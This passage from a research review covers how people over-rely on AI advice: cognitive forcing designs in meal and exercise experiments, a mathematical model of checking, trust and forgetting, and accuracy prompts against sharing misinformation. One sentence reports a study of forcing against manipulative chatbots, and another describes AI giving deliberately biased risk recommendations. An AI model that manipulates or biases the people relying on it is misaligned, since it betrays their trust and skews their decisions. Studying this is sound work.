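The forcing designs used the same explanation but did not show it immediately. In the "update" design, participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the "wait" design, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

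Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. If a plate held a large serving of rice, for example, the rice would be missing from the AI's list. Participants could therefore catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
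| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately. But they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI, who got about half of them right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

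Forcing also did not significantly improve performance across all the meals. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of them, so a 19-point improvement on those meals should have raised the overall average by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies people in the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, perhaps because they sometimes rejected good advice. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that forcing is most useful when the AI's errors are common or serious. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for decisions it is likely to improve.

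When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But they disliked the forcing designs only mildly. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.6 and the ordinary designs 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. A company that chose a design by user ratings would probably show the AI's suggestion immediately.

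### Later tests of forcing

The meal task had a clear right answer, and the photograph contained the evidence people needed to correct the AI, but many decisions aren't like that. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people received biased AI recommendations for decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, possibly because thinking longer helps only if people have some way to tell that the advice is wrong. In a single case, a recommendation that exaggerates the danger may look like reasonable caution. Poonsiriwong and colleagues themselves found no significant benefit from forcing against manipulative chatbots.

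The effect of forcing may also depend on what people have to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing questions in an experiment with 214 people who did writing tasks with AI, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. A plan to summarise the reviews might assume that they all came from real customers. A second group answered questions about how the result would change if the AI altered an important step. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered neither.

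The questions about assumptions worked best, reducing overreliance without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining them with what-if questions had no clear advantage and may have been counterproductive. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Perhaps looking for assumptions draws attention to flaws in the current plan, while a what-if question leads people to think about a different one.

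Designers can also hold back part of the answer. In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and even less when it showed the complete solution. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' results if a full solution is easier to check than a partial one.

### What people learn when they decide first

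None of these results shows that people judged better once the AI was gone. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this directly in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* In three online experiments, participants compared pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat.

Each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first alone, received some form of help with the second, and answered the third alone. For some facts, participants learned only whether their answer to the second question was right. For others, they also read a brief explanation after answering. For the rest, they got help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which worked differently in each experiment.

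Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and third questions. Someone who went from 50 to 75 percent correct would score 0.5, because they closed half the gap to a perfect score. Someone who fell from 50 to 25 percent would score −0.5.

| What the AI provided | Learning with AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
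|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation and explanation, before the person decided | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after the person decided | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before the person decided | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three versions of the AI improved people's answers while they had it. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than they did from being told whether their own answers were right, even when they had to decide first. They learned much more when the AI gave them a fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, and left them to choose the meal. The researchers repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same result.

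The failure of the decide-first design is puzzling because people did learn when they answered a question and then saw the result with an explanation. In both cases, they made an attempt and then saw the relevant fact. But in the decide-first design, the Meal Assistant offered a recommendation they could adopt instead of telling them whether their own answer was right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without working through the explanation. People may also have paid more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional advice from a computer.

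The instructions warned that the Meal Assistant might be wrong, but it never was, so these experiments can't show whether any of the designs reduces overreliance. A false explanation might mislead people even without a recommendation. The final questions came within minutes of the help. The screen layout may also have contributed to the result, because arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other designs.

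### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

People can learn from an AI that makes recommendations if its explanations address their mistakes. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 online participants to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, enjoys indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons pilates suits her. A contrastive explanation compares pilates with the answer many people would give, resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

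The researchers produced such explanations by fitting one model to an exercise expert's choices and another to the choices of untrained people. The second model predicted the most tempting wrong answer. The software then compared that answer with the AI's suggestion on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 put the differences into words. The AI's suggestions were correct about 71 percent of the time.

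Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned type of help, then five more alone. In one group, participants made their own choice before the AI explained how its suggestion compared with theirs. The table shows results adjusted for scores on the first five questions.

| | Right answers during practice | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right answers afterwards, unaided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
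| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Own decision first, then contrast | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely human answer scored 8 percentage points higher on a five-question test afterwards than those who saw ordinary explanations. That is a difference of 0.35 SD, or less than half a question. But they were no better at catching the AI's errors, so a design can teach people something about a task without protecting them from bad advice while they do it. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help got 14 percent of the questions right, compared with 29 percent for people who answered the same questions without it.

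Deciding first added no clear benefit. People who did so scored 4 points higher afterwards than people given ordinary explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, and they accepted wrong suggestions just as often. Buçinca and colleagues think the contrast may have cancelled out the benefit of deciding first, because it gave people specific reasons to abandon their own choice. Those reasons were misleading when the person was right and the AI was wrong. People who decided first also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw the contrast before deciding. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

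The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 percent with AI help but describe no such rule for the no-AI group. This may make the AI groups look better than they should, but it doesn't affect the comparison between types of explanation. The final test again came right after practice, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question. Instead of telling the man that he can't draw conclusions about healthy people from the tea study because every patient had high blood pressure, it might ask, "If every patient had high blood pressure, what can you learn from the study about people who don't?" Danry and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people distinguished sound from faulty logic better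 when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. This is evidence that Socratic questions from an AI help people catch bad arguments, but it doesn't show that people learn to ask the questions themselves.

### People who enjoy thinking

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes effort, so this approach may work best for people who are willing to make that effort. Psychologists use a short questionnaire to measure how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which they call need for cognition. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often and solved more puzzles when its advice was wrong.

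Buçinca and colleagues split the participants in the meal experiment in half by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both choices right from 2 to 11 percent. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between them and others.

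The same data also support a more hopeful reading, that with forcing, people who don't enjoy thinking were nearly as likely as others to notice the ingredient the AI had missed. Forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. On this reading, low scorers did worse mainly because they also had to find the best replacement, a harder task on which they generally scored lower.

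Other experiments are similarly mixed. Vejandla and colleagues' forcing designs did especially badly among people with a low need for cognition. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments with explanations alone, people with a high need for cognition learned more than those with a low one (0.39 against 0.26). In the exercise experiment, need for cognition did not significantly affect how much people learned from contrastive explanations. But people who scored high on open-minded thinking, a readiness to weigh evidence against their own views, got 52 percent right after seeing the contrast with a likely human answer, compared with 42 percent for low scorers.

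In the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking more) liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones. People with a low need for cognition rated the two about the same, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit them, since they could benefit from it and might not mind it.

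## A formal model of checking, learning and forgetting

People check an assistant's answers less as they come to trust it. If checking is also how they learn to judge evidence, an assistant that is always right may teach its users less than one that sometimes errs. In October 2026, Trattner turned this idea into a mathematical model called Verification Learning Theory. The model covers the period from a person's practice with an assistant to a test without it months later. Trattner has simulated it on a computer, but nobody has tested it on people.

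The model covers practice in which people judge claims using evidence they are given. After each claim, they read a correct explanation, from a source other than the assistant, that names the rule that decides the case. Few people who ask a chatbot about a health claim get such an explanation, so the model fits a course or training program better than everyday use.

### Copying a verdict or checking the evidence

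Trattner's main example is a claim that adults who don't exercise regularly perform better with a certain sports drink. The only evidence is a trial in which trained athletes performed better with the drink. The trial doesn't show how the drink affects such adults, so the right response is to withhold judgment. The rule here is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. The model has three other rules, which cover causal claims based only on an association, claims based on a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and claims that go beyond the dose, duration or setting tested.

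Suppose the assistant correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient. In a copyable task, the person only has to accept the claim, reject it or withhold judgment, and can get this right by repeating the assistant's verdict. In a check-requiring task, the person has to answer a question that the verdict doesn't settle. Trattner's version asks which of these changes to the trial, with the same results, would change the right response:

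- The participants were adults who do not exercise regularly.
- The participants were younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers used a cycling test instead of a running test.

Only the first change matters, because it would make accepting the claim the right response. Someone who picks the second has also checked, but unsuccessfully.

This task requires a check only because the assistant gives nothing but a verdict. A student with an open chatbot could also paste in the question about the trial.

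### Generation, retrieval and spacing

The model draws on three findings about memory. The first, the generation effect, is that people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. In a typical experiment, they learn word pairs either by reading them or by filling in missing letters. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* (Grudzien and Unsworth, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found an average benefit of 0.50 SD when the same people did both tasks, but only 0.28 SD when separate groups did them. One possible reason is that people who do both give less attention to the words they only have to read. The smaller figure is more relevant here because someone who always copies from an assistant doesn't switch between reading answers and producing them.

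Retrieval practice means trying to recall something instead of studying it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had one group of students study a short passage in four sessions, while another studied it in one session and then tried to recall it three times. Five minutes later, the study group remembered 83 percent of the passage and the recall group 71 percent. A week later, the study group remembered 40 percent and the recall group 61 percent, although the study group had read the passage about 14 times and the recall group only three or four. The study group had also been more confident that it would remember the passage.

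Spaced practice, like that of the students who learned French vocabulary over three days, also helps in many classrooms. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, found an average benefit of 0.54 SD across 31 comparisons. But it may not help with every kind of learning. *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention* reports no dependable benefit for mathematical procedures, which arguably resemble rules for judging evidence more than vocabulary does.

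### How trust affects checking

In the model, a person's trust in the assistant starts from what they have been told and changes as they see its verdicts proved right or wrong:

*ρ* = (*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Here *ρ* is perceived reliability, from 0 to 1, and *ρ*₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect. The person has seen *n* verdicts, of which *m* were right. *κ* is the weight the person gives to what they were told, measured in verdicts.

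Suppose someone hears that the assistant errs on one claim in five, so *ρ*₀ = 0.8, and gives this statement the weight of 10 verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts, perceived reliability is (8 + 20) / 30 = 0.93. If four of the 20 had been wrong, it would be (8 + 16) / 30 = 0.80. If someone hears that the assistant is always right and never sees it err, perceived reliability stays at 1.

The chance that the person checks the evidence for the next claim is

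*q* = *T* + (1 − *T*)*h*

where *T* is 1 for a check-requiring task and 0 for a copyable one. In a check-requiring task, *q* is therefore 1, which assumes that people answer in earnest. In a copyable task, *q* equals *h*, the chance that the person chooses to check. It falls as perceived reliability or the effort of checking rises, and rises with the person's confidence in their own judgment.

Trattner's simulation uses an S-shaped curve for *h*. For a person of average confidence and a check of average effort, one such curve is

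*h* = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 10(1 − *ρ*)))

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The values 2 and 10 are invented. With this curve, the person checks 12 percent of the time when perceived reliability is 1, 21 percent when it is 0.93, and 50 percent when it is 0.80.

Checking less as trust rises can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a model of workers who check AI output, in which checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls below a threshold. A worker who stops at that point makes the right choice for the job at hand but, in Trattner's model, also gives up practice.

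### How checks turn into later judgment

Each practice claim adds a memory trace to the rule that decides it. The trace has a weight, *w*, of 1 if the person checked the evidence, successfully or not. If the person only read the explanation, the weight is a smaller number, *ε*. The strength of the rule at time *t* is

*A* = ln[exp(*β*) + Σ *w*ⱼ(*t* − *t*ⱼ)^(−*d*ⱼ)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp, and *β* is the rule's strength before practice. The sum Σ runs over all the traces. Trace *j* was formed at time *t*ⱼ with weight *w*ⱼ, and it fades at the rate

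*d*ⱼ = *δ* exp(*A*ⱼ) + *α*

where *A*ⱼ is the rule's strength just before that trace was formed, and *δ* and *α* are constants. A trace therefore fades faster if the rule was already strong. Times are in seconds, but forgetting slows down between sessions, so the model multiplies that time by a small number, *ψ*.

Pavlik and Anderson (2005) developed this forgetting rule in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory* to explain how people learn Japanese words. In their conference paper *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, its predictions were typically within about 5 percentage points of the share of words people got right. But the formula may not work as well for a rule about evidence, which is more complicated than a word pair.

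Suppose the sports-drink claim comes after the 20 verdicts above and is the first that requires the rule about who took part. Let *β* = −3, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.2, *α* = 0.15 and *ψ* = 0.03. The new trace fades at a rate of 0.2 × exp(−3) + 0.15 = 0.16. After 90 days, which *ψ* scales down to 2.7 days, or 233,280 seconds, a check contributes 233,280^(−0.16) = 0.138. The rule's strength is then ln(0.050 + 0.138) = −1.67. If the person only read the explanation, the contribution is a tenth as large, and the strength is −2.75.

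The chance of recognising that a new claim calls for the rule is

*π* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*A* − *τ*) / *σ*))

where *τ* is the strength at which recognition is as likely as not, and *σ* sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. With *τ* = −2 and *σ* = 0.5, the chance is 66 percent after a check and 18 percent after reading alone, compared with 12 percent without any practice.

The table combines these steps. The average trace is *q* + (1 − *q*)*ε*, and the last column is the average of 66 and 18 percent, weighted by how often people check.

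| Practice | Perceived reliability | Chance of a check | Average trace | Chance of recognising the rule after 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyable task, assistant always right | 1.00 | 12% | 0.21 | 24% |
| Copyable task, assistant said to err but never does | 0.93 | 21% | 0.29 | 28% |
| Copyable task, assistant said to err and does | 0.80 | 50% | 0.55 | 42% |
| Check-requiring task, any of these assistants | 0.80–1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 66% |

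In the model, recognising the rule makes a correct judgment more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The judgment also depends on how plausible the claim sounds and on any general tendency the person has to accept or reject claims.

The forgetting rule also accounts for the benefit of spacing. If the person makes a second check two minutes after the first, the rule being learned is still strong in memory, so the new trace fades at a rate of 0.25. If the second check comes a week after the first, its trace fades at 0.20. Ninety days after the second check, the trace from the one-week gap contributes 0.083, compared with 0.044 for the trace from the two-minute gap.

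### Why a flawless assistant may teach less

Trattner uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that an always-correct assistant teaches less than one known to err. In the table, people who used the erring assistant are much more likely to recognise the rule, because they check its verdicts more often. Falsely warning people that an assistant errs helps less, because their trust recovers as correct verdicts accumulate. When the task requires a check, people learn the same amount with all three assistants. This follows from the assumption that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it.

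Trattner simulated 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions and a test 90 days later, using 1,000 sets of values for the model's constants. With the copyable task, the simulated people checked an average of 16 percent of claims if the assistant was always right, 40 percent if they had been falsely warned of errors, and 57 percent if it made errors. Test accuracy was averaged over claims that people should accept, reject or withhold judgment on. Compared with the flawless assistant, the erring assistant raised test accuracy by a median of 3.6 points and the false warning raised it by 2.4 points. With the flawless assistant, the check-requiring task raised test accuracy by 5.8 points compared with the copyable task.

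These figures don't predict what a real trial would find. Trattner chose the ranges of values partly so that the gains would be neither negligible nor at their maximum.

Even if the theory is right, tutors shouldn't necessarily make mistakes on purpose. In the simulation, requiring a check taught more than errors did, and it doesn't make the assistant less accurate. Outside a course, there may be nobody to correct the errors. Telling users a credible error rate might also prompt some checking. Trattner expects a generic notice that AI can make mistakes to have only a small effect that fades as users see correct answers. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked descriptions that focused on AI getting things wrong, but one wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong."

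### Assumptions that may not hold

The theory depends on explanations teaching much less than checks, which may not be true for novices. Someone who has never thought about who takes part in a trial may learn a lot from a worked example. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies found that students who knew little about a topic learned about 0.5 SD more from teaching with a lot of support than from teaching with little. In the simulation, raising *ε* to 0.3 halved the gain from the task that required a check, to 2.9 points, and raising it to 0.6 cut the gain to 1 point.

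People who distrust an assistant may not check its answers either. Shaw and Nave's paid participants still followed most of the chatbot's wrong advice, even with feedback after each puzzle. Other people may also distrust the assistant's explanations once they have seen it fail. When Trattner assumed that people would learn half as much from every explanation after the first error, the assistant that made errors taught less than the flawless one in 24 percent of the simulations, even with the copyable task.

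The model also doesn't explain how people work out which rule an unfamiliar claim calls for. It assigns each test claim its rule and assumes that a stronger rule is easier to recognise. In *Judging the credibility of websites*, Foot-Seymour and Wiseheart (2022) report a classroom trial that tested something close to this assumption. The 716 pupils had three lessons, either on consecutive days or a week apart. Thirty-five days later, the pupils with weekly lessons remembered an average of 2.6 of the four categories they had learned for judging a website, compared with 2.3 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the weekly group used no more of the categories than the others when judging two new websites, and their ratings were no more accurate. An earlier trial by the same team found that spacing helped pupils use what they had learned, so the evidence is mixed.

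Existing experiments with AI don't settle the matter. People learned little from Gajos and Mamykina's decide-first design, but Trattner's theory doesn't cover that design because the AI itself supplied the explanation. Trattner also cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which unaided accuracy fell, but the study had no comparison group.

### Rival accounts and the proposed test

Several other theories could explain why people learn more from an assistant they doubt. The table compares their predictions about later unaided judgment.

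| What drives later judgment | Does requiring a check help? | Does a false warning help with a copyable task? | Does it help when the task requires a check? | Is there a gain on rules not practised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alone (Trattner's theory) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks, plus deeper thinking when in doubt | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Greater caution | No prediction | More caution only | More caution only | More caution only |
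| Explanations, with or without checks | No | No | No | No |
| The task and errors people actually see | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effort of any kind | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes |

In another simulation, Trattner made the simulated people less willing to accept claims but no better at using any rule. Their accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims they should have accepted and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds of claim. Trattner therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately for all three kinds.

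Trattner proposes a trial with four main groups, all using an assistant that never errs. Researchers would tell two groups that it is always right, and two that it errs at a stated rate. Within each pair, one group would do the copyable task and the other the check-requiring task. Everyone would see the same claims, verdicts and explanations, then judge claims on new topics months later without the assistant. If the theory is right, the false warning will help the group doing the copyable task but make no meaningful difference to the group doing the check-requiring one. Some additional groups would have an assistant that really errs. Others would do a copyable task that takes as long as the check-requiring one, to test whether effort alone teaches anything. The false warning is a deception, so the trial would need ethical approval and a debriefing.

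The trial would need to be large. Individual scores in the simulation had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the 2.4-point gain from a false warning is about 0.2 SD. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting it would take about 400 people per group. Showing that the warning changes scores by less than 2 points when the task requires a check would take about 530 per group, and showing that it changes them by less than 1 point would take about 2,100.

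Even the larger trial might not separate the theory from its closest rival. When Trattner assumed that doubt doubles how much people learn from each check and explanation, the warning added only 0.9 points with the task that required checking. Cutting practice from eight claims per rule to three raised this to 2.2 points, because people had more left to learn. A trial with less practice would therefore be more informative.

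The four main groups would also leave out the comparison that matters most to a school, practice without AI. An erring assistant could teach more than a flawless one and still be no better than studying the evidence without an assistant. In Turkey, students who used GPT Tutor outscored those who used the open chatbot but not those who used a textbook. Trattner suggests adding a group that gets no verdicts. Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a companion protocol for such studies, includes one group that practises without AI and another that gets no additional practice.

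## Accuracy prompts and pauses for thought

Participants in Trattner's proposed trial know that they have to judge every claim, but people scrolling through social media often share a claim without considering whether it is true. An accuracy prompt briefly reminds them to consider this, for example by asking them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. It takes a few seconds and teaches nothing about evidence. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand and their colleagues have tested such prompts on tens of thousands of people, mostly by asking them right afterwards which headlines they would share.

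### Sharing headlines that people don't believe

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed 1,015 Americans 36 political headlines from social media, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but said they would consider sharing true ones only 6 points more often. One false headline reported the arrest of more than 500 migrants with suicide vests. 16 percent of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51 percent said they would consider sharing it.

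People might share false headlines because they believe them, because they care more about something else, such as their party, or because they aren't thinking about accuracy. To compare these explanations, the researchers asked another group to rate the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it. Rating the headlines first eliminated 51 percent of the sharing of false headlines seen in a control group. Another 33 percent involved headlines that people rated as accurate, and the remaining 16 percent involved headlines they had just rated as inaccurate. The 51 percent attributed to inattention may be too high, because someone who has just marked a headline as false may avoid sharing it simply to look consistent.

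### The limited-attention model

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe a mathematical model of this explanation. A simplified version with only two motives is

*U* = *gC* − *abF*

where *U* is the value a person sees in sharing a headline. *C* is how appealing the headline is, for instance because it is funny or suits the person's politics, and *g* is how much the person cares about appeal. *F* is how misleading the headline seems when the person thinks about it, and *b* is how much the person dislikes sharing misleading content. Finally, *a* is 1 if accuracy is on the person's mind and 0 if it isn't. The full model has several kinds of appeal and assumes that people can attend to only some of their motives at once.

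Suppose the man with the herbal tea sees two headlines. He dislikes misleading people more than he enjoys an appealing story, so *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.6. He shares a headline if *U* is above zero.

| Headline | *C* | *F* | *U* if accuracy is not on his mind | *U* if it is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Herbal tea prevents heart disease | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Tea lowered blood pressure in a small study | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

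If he thinks about accuracy 30 percent of the time, he shares the first headline 70 percent of the time. If a prompt raises that 30 percent to 50, he shares it half the time. He shares the second headline either way. The prompt has raised the average weight on accuracy, *ab*, from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing what he cares about or how well he judges evidence.

If the first headline seems plausible to him, so that *F* is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the headline's value is 0.4 even when he thinks about accuracy, and the prompt makes no difference. A reminder can't help someone who doesn't know that lower blood pressure and fewer heart attacks are different results.

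### Prompts in surveys and on Twitter

In three survey experiments, Pennycook and colleagues had some participants rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before saying which political headlines they would share. This reduced their willingness to share false headlines. Their willingness to share true headlines barely changed in the two experiments that reported it separately. Rating how funny a headline was had no such effect, so the benefit didn't come merely from answering a question first.

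The team then tested the prompt on 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. They sent each user a private message asking about the accuracy of a single headline. They randomly chose the date of each message, which let them compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one.

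Fact-checkers had rated the trustworthiness of news sites from 0 to 1, giving the *New York Times* 0.93 and Breitbart 0.16. The sites these users shared averaged 0.34 before the experiment. In the 24 hours after the message, the average rose by 0.007, or about 2 percent. Counting only days on which users would have tweeted, the increase was about 5 percent. Many users probably never read the message, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The improvement appeared only when users shared other people's posts without comment. The inattention explanation would predict this, since sharing a post that way presumably takes less thought than writing one.

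In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 experiments their group had run on American samples from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the experiments were unpublished, so the result doesn't depend on which ones journals accepted. The table converts willingness to share to a scale from 0 to 100.

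| | No prompt | After a prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| False headlines | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| True headlines | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Difference (sharing discernment) | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Discernment rose by 72 percent, but this was only about 4 points because the starting difference was so small. Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines people found least plausible, as the model predicts. The prompts had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

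Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran a similar experiment with 34,286 people, using headlines about COVID-19. In every country, people distinguished true from false headlines better when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. An accuracy prompt narrowed this gap on average and worked best in countries where the gap was widest. Four short tips on spotting false news had about half the effect of the prompt, yet participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful.

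*Combating misinformation*, a study led by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, tested nine prominent interventions under identical conditions with 33,233 Americans. Many kinds of intervention improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share, so inattention is probably only one of several problems that interventions can address.

### A weaker replication and a dispute about Republicans

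An independent replication found a smaller effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated a 2020 experiment by Pennycook's group in which a prompt had nearly tripled sharing discernment for COVID-19 headlines. They found no significant effect with 701 participants. They then recruited 882 more, as their plan required, and found a significant effect in the combined sample, about half the size of the original. They didn't correct for testing the data twice, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

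The two experiments differed mainly in their control groups. After a prompt, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 SD in both. Without a prompt, it was 0.05 SD in the original and 0.10 SD in the replication. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more alert to false claims about the pandemic by the time of the replication. Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis supports this kind of explanation, because prompts had less effect on sets of headlines that people already shared with more discernment.

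Roozenbeek and colleagues also pointed out that the researchers who ran the original experiment had expected people to share fewer false headlines, but people shared more true ones instead. In the pooled analysis, published later, nearly all of the change came from false headlines, which supports the original prediction.

The teams also disagreed about whether prompts work on Republicans. The replication found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties could be due to chance. In reply, Pennycook and Rand reported no significant party difference in their more representative samples. Prompts worked less well on Republicans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but still improved their discernment.

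Researchers from both sides then analysed the evidence together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) reports 70 analyses of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The results partly supported both sides. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but about half suggested a somewhat smaller effect on them than on Democrats or liberals. The party difference was significant for the most common prompt, which asks people to rate a single headline.

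### Whether more thinking helps

Some psychologists doubt that reflection makes people more accurate about politics. They think people use reasoning to defend what their own side believes, so partisans who think longer should get better at justifying convenient falsehoods.

Pennycook and Rand cite a 2020 experiment that they ran with Bence Bago to test this idea. Participants first judged each headline quickly, under time pressure and while holding something else in memory. They then saw it again and could reconsider for as long as they liked. This time they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The gap in belief between headlines that suited their politics and headlines that didn't was no larger than before, though it should have grown if reflection mainly served to defend existing views. Similarly, in the 2021 survey experiments, accuracy prompts improved discernment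 more for headlines that favoured the participant's own party.

These results count against the strong claim that thinking makes partisans more biased. But judging a headline in a survey is an easy case, and people may reason differently when they defend a long-held belief with arguments ready.

Simply urging people to think may achieve little. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* reports four experiments in which researchers told some people to rely on emotion, told others to rely on reason, and gave a control group neither instruction. The emotion group believed false headlines more than the control group did. The reason group did no better than the control group, perhaps because most people already try to reason when a researcher asks whether something is true.

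In all 16 countries that Arechar and colleagues studied, people who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. This doesn't show that practising such puzzles would help. In PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, the researcher Mikey Biddlestone said that reflective thinking alone, "like solving brainteasers", didn't reliably make people less susceptible to misinformation, and that open-mindedness seemed to matter more.

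Pennycook and Rand leave open whether accuracy prompts make people reflect more or only change what they reflect on. Unlike cognitive forcing, an accuracy prompt doesn't require people to commit to a judgment of the claim in front of them.

### A lesson that needed a reminder

Inoculation teaches people to recognize a manipulation technique so that they can resist it later. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five studies of a lesson about emotional manipulation. The 7,286 participants judged true and false headlines, some of each written in manipulative emotional language.

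The lesson, a short video, helped people recognise emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. This isn't surprising, since "Doctors stunned by miracle tea" and "Tea prevents heart disease, study finds" can be equally misleading, but only the first is emotionally manipulative. When the researchers combined the lesson with an accuracy prompt, people became better at telling true headlines from false ones, mainly because they believed more of the true ones. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suspect that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media.

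In the limited-attention model, a lesson can improve someone's estimate of *F*, but the estimate affects what they share only when accuracy is on their mind. A prompt draws attention to the person's existing estimate without improving it. The five studies measured belief rather than sharing, so the model doesn't strictly apply to them, but lessons and prompts may complement each other in a similar way.

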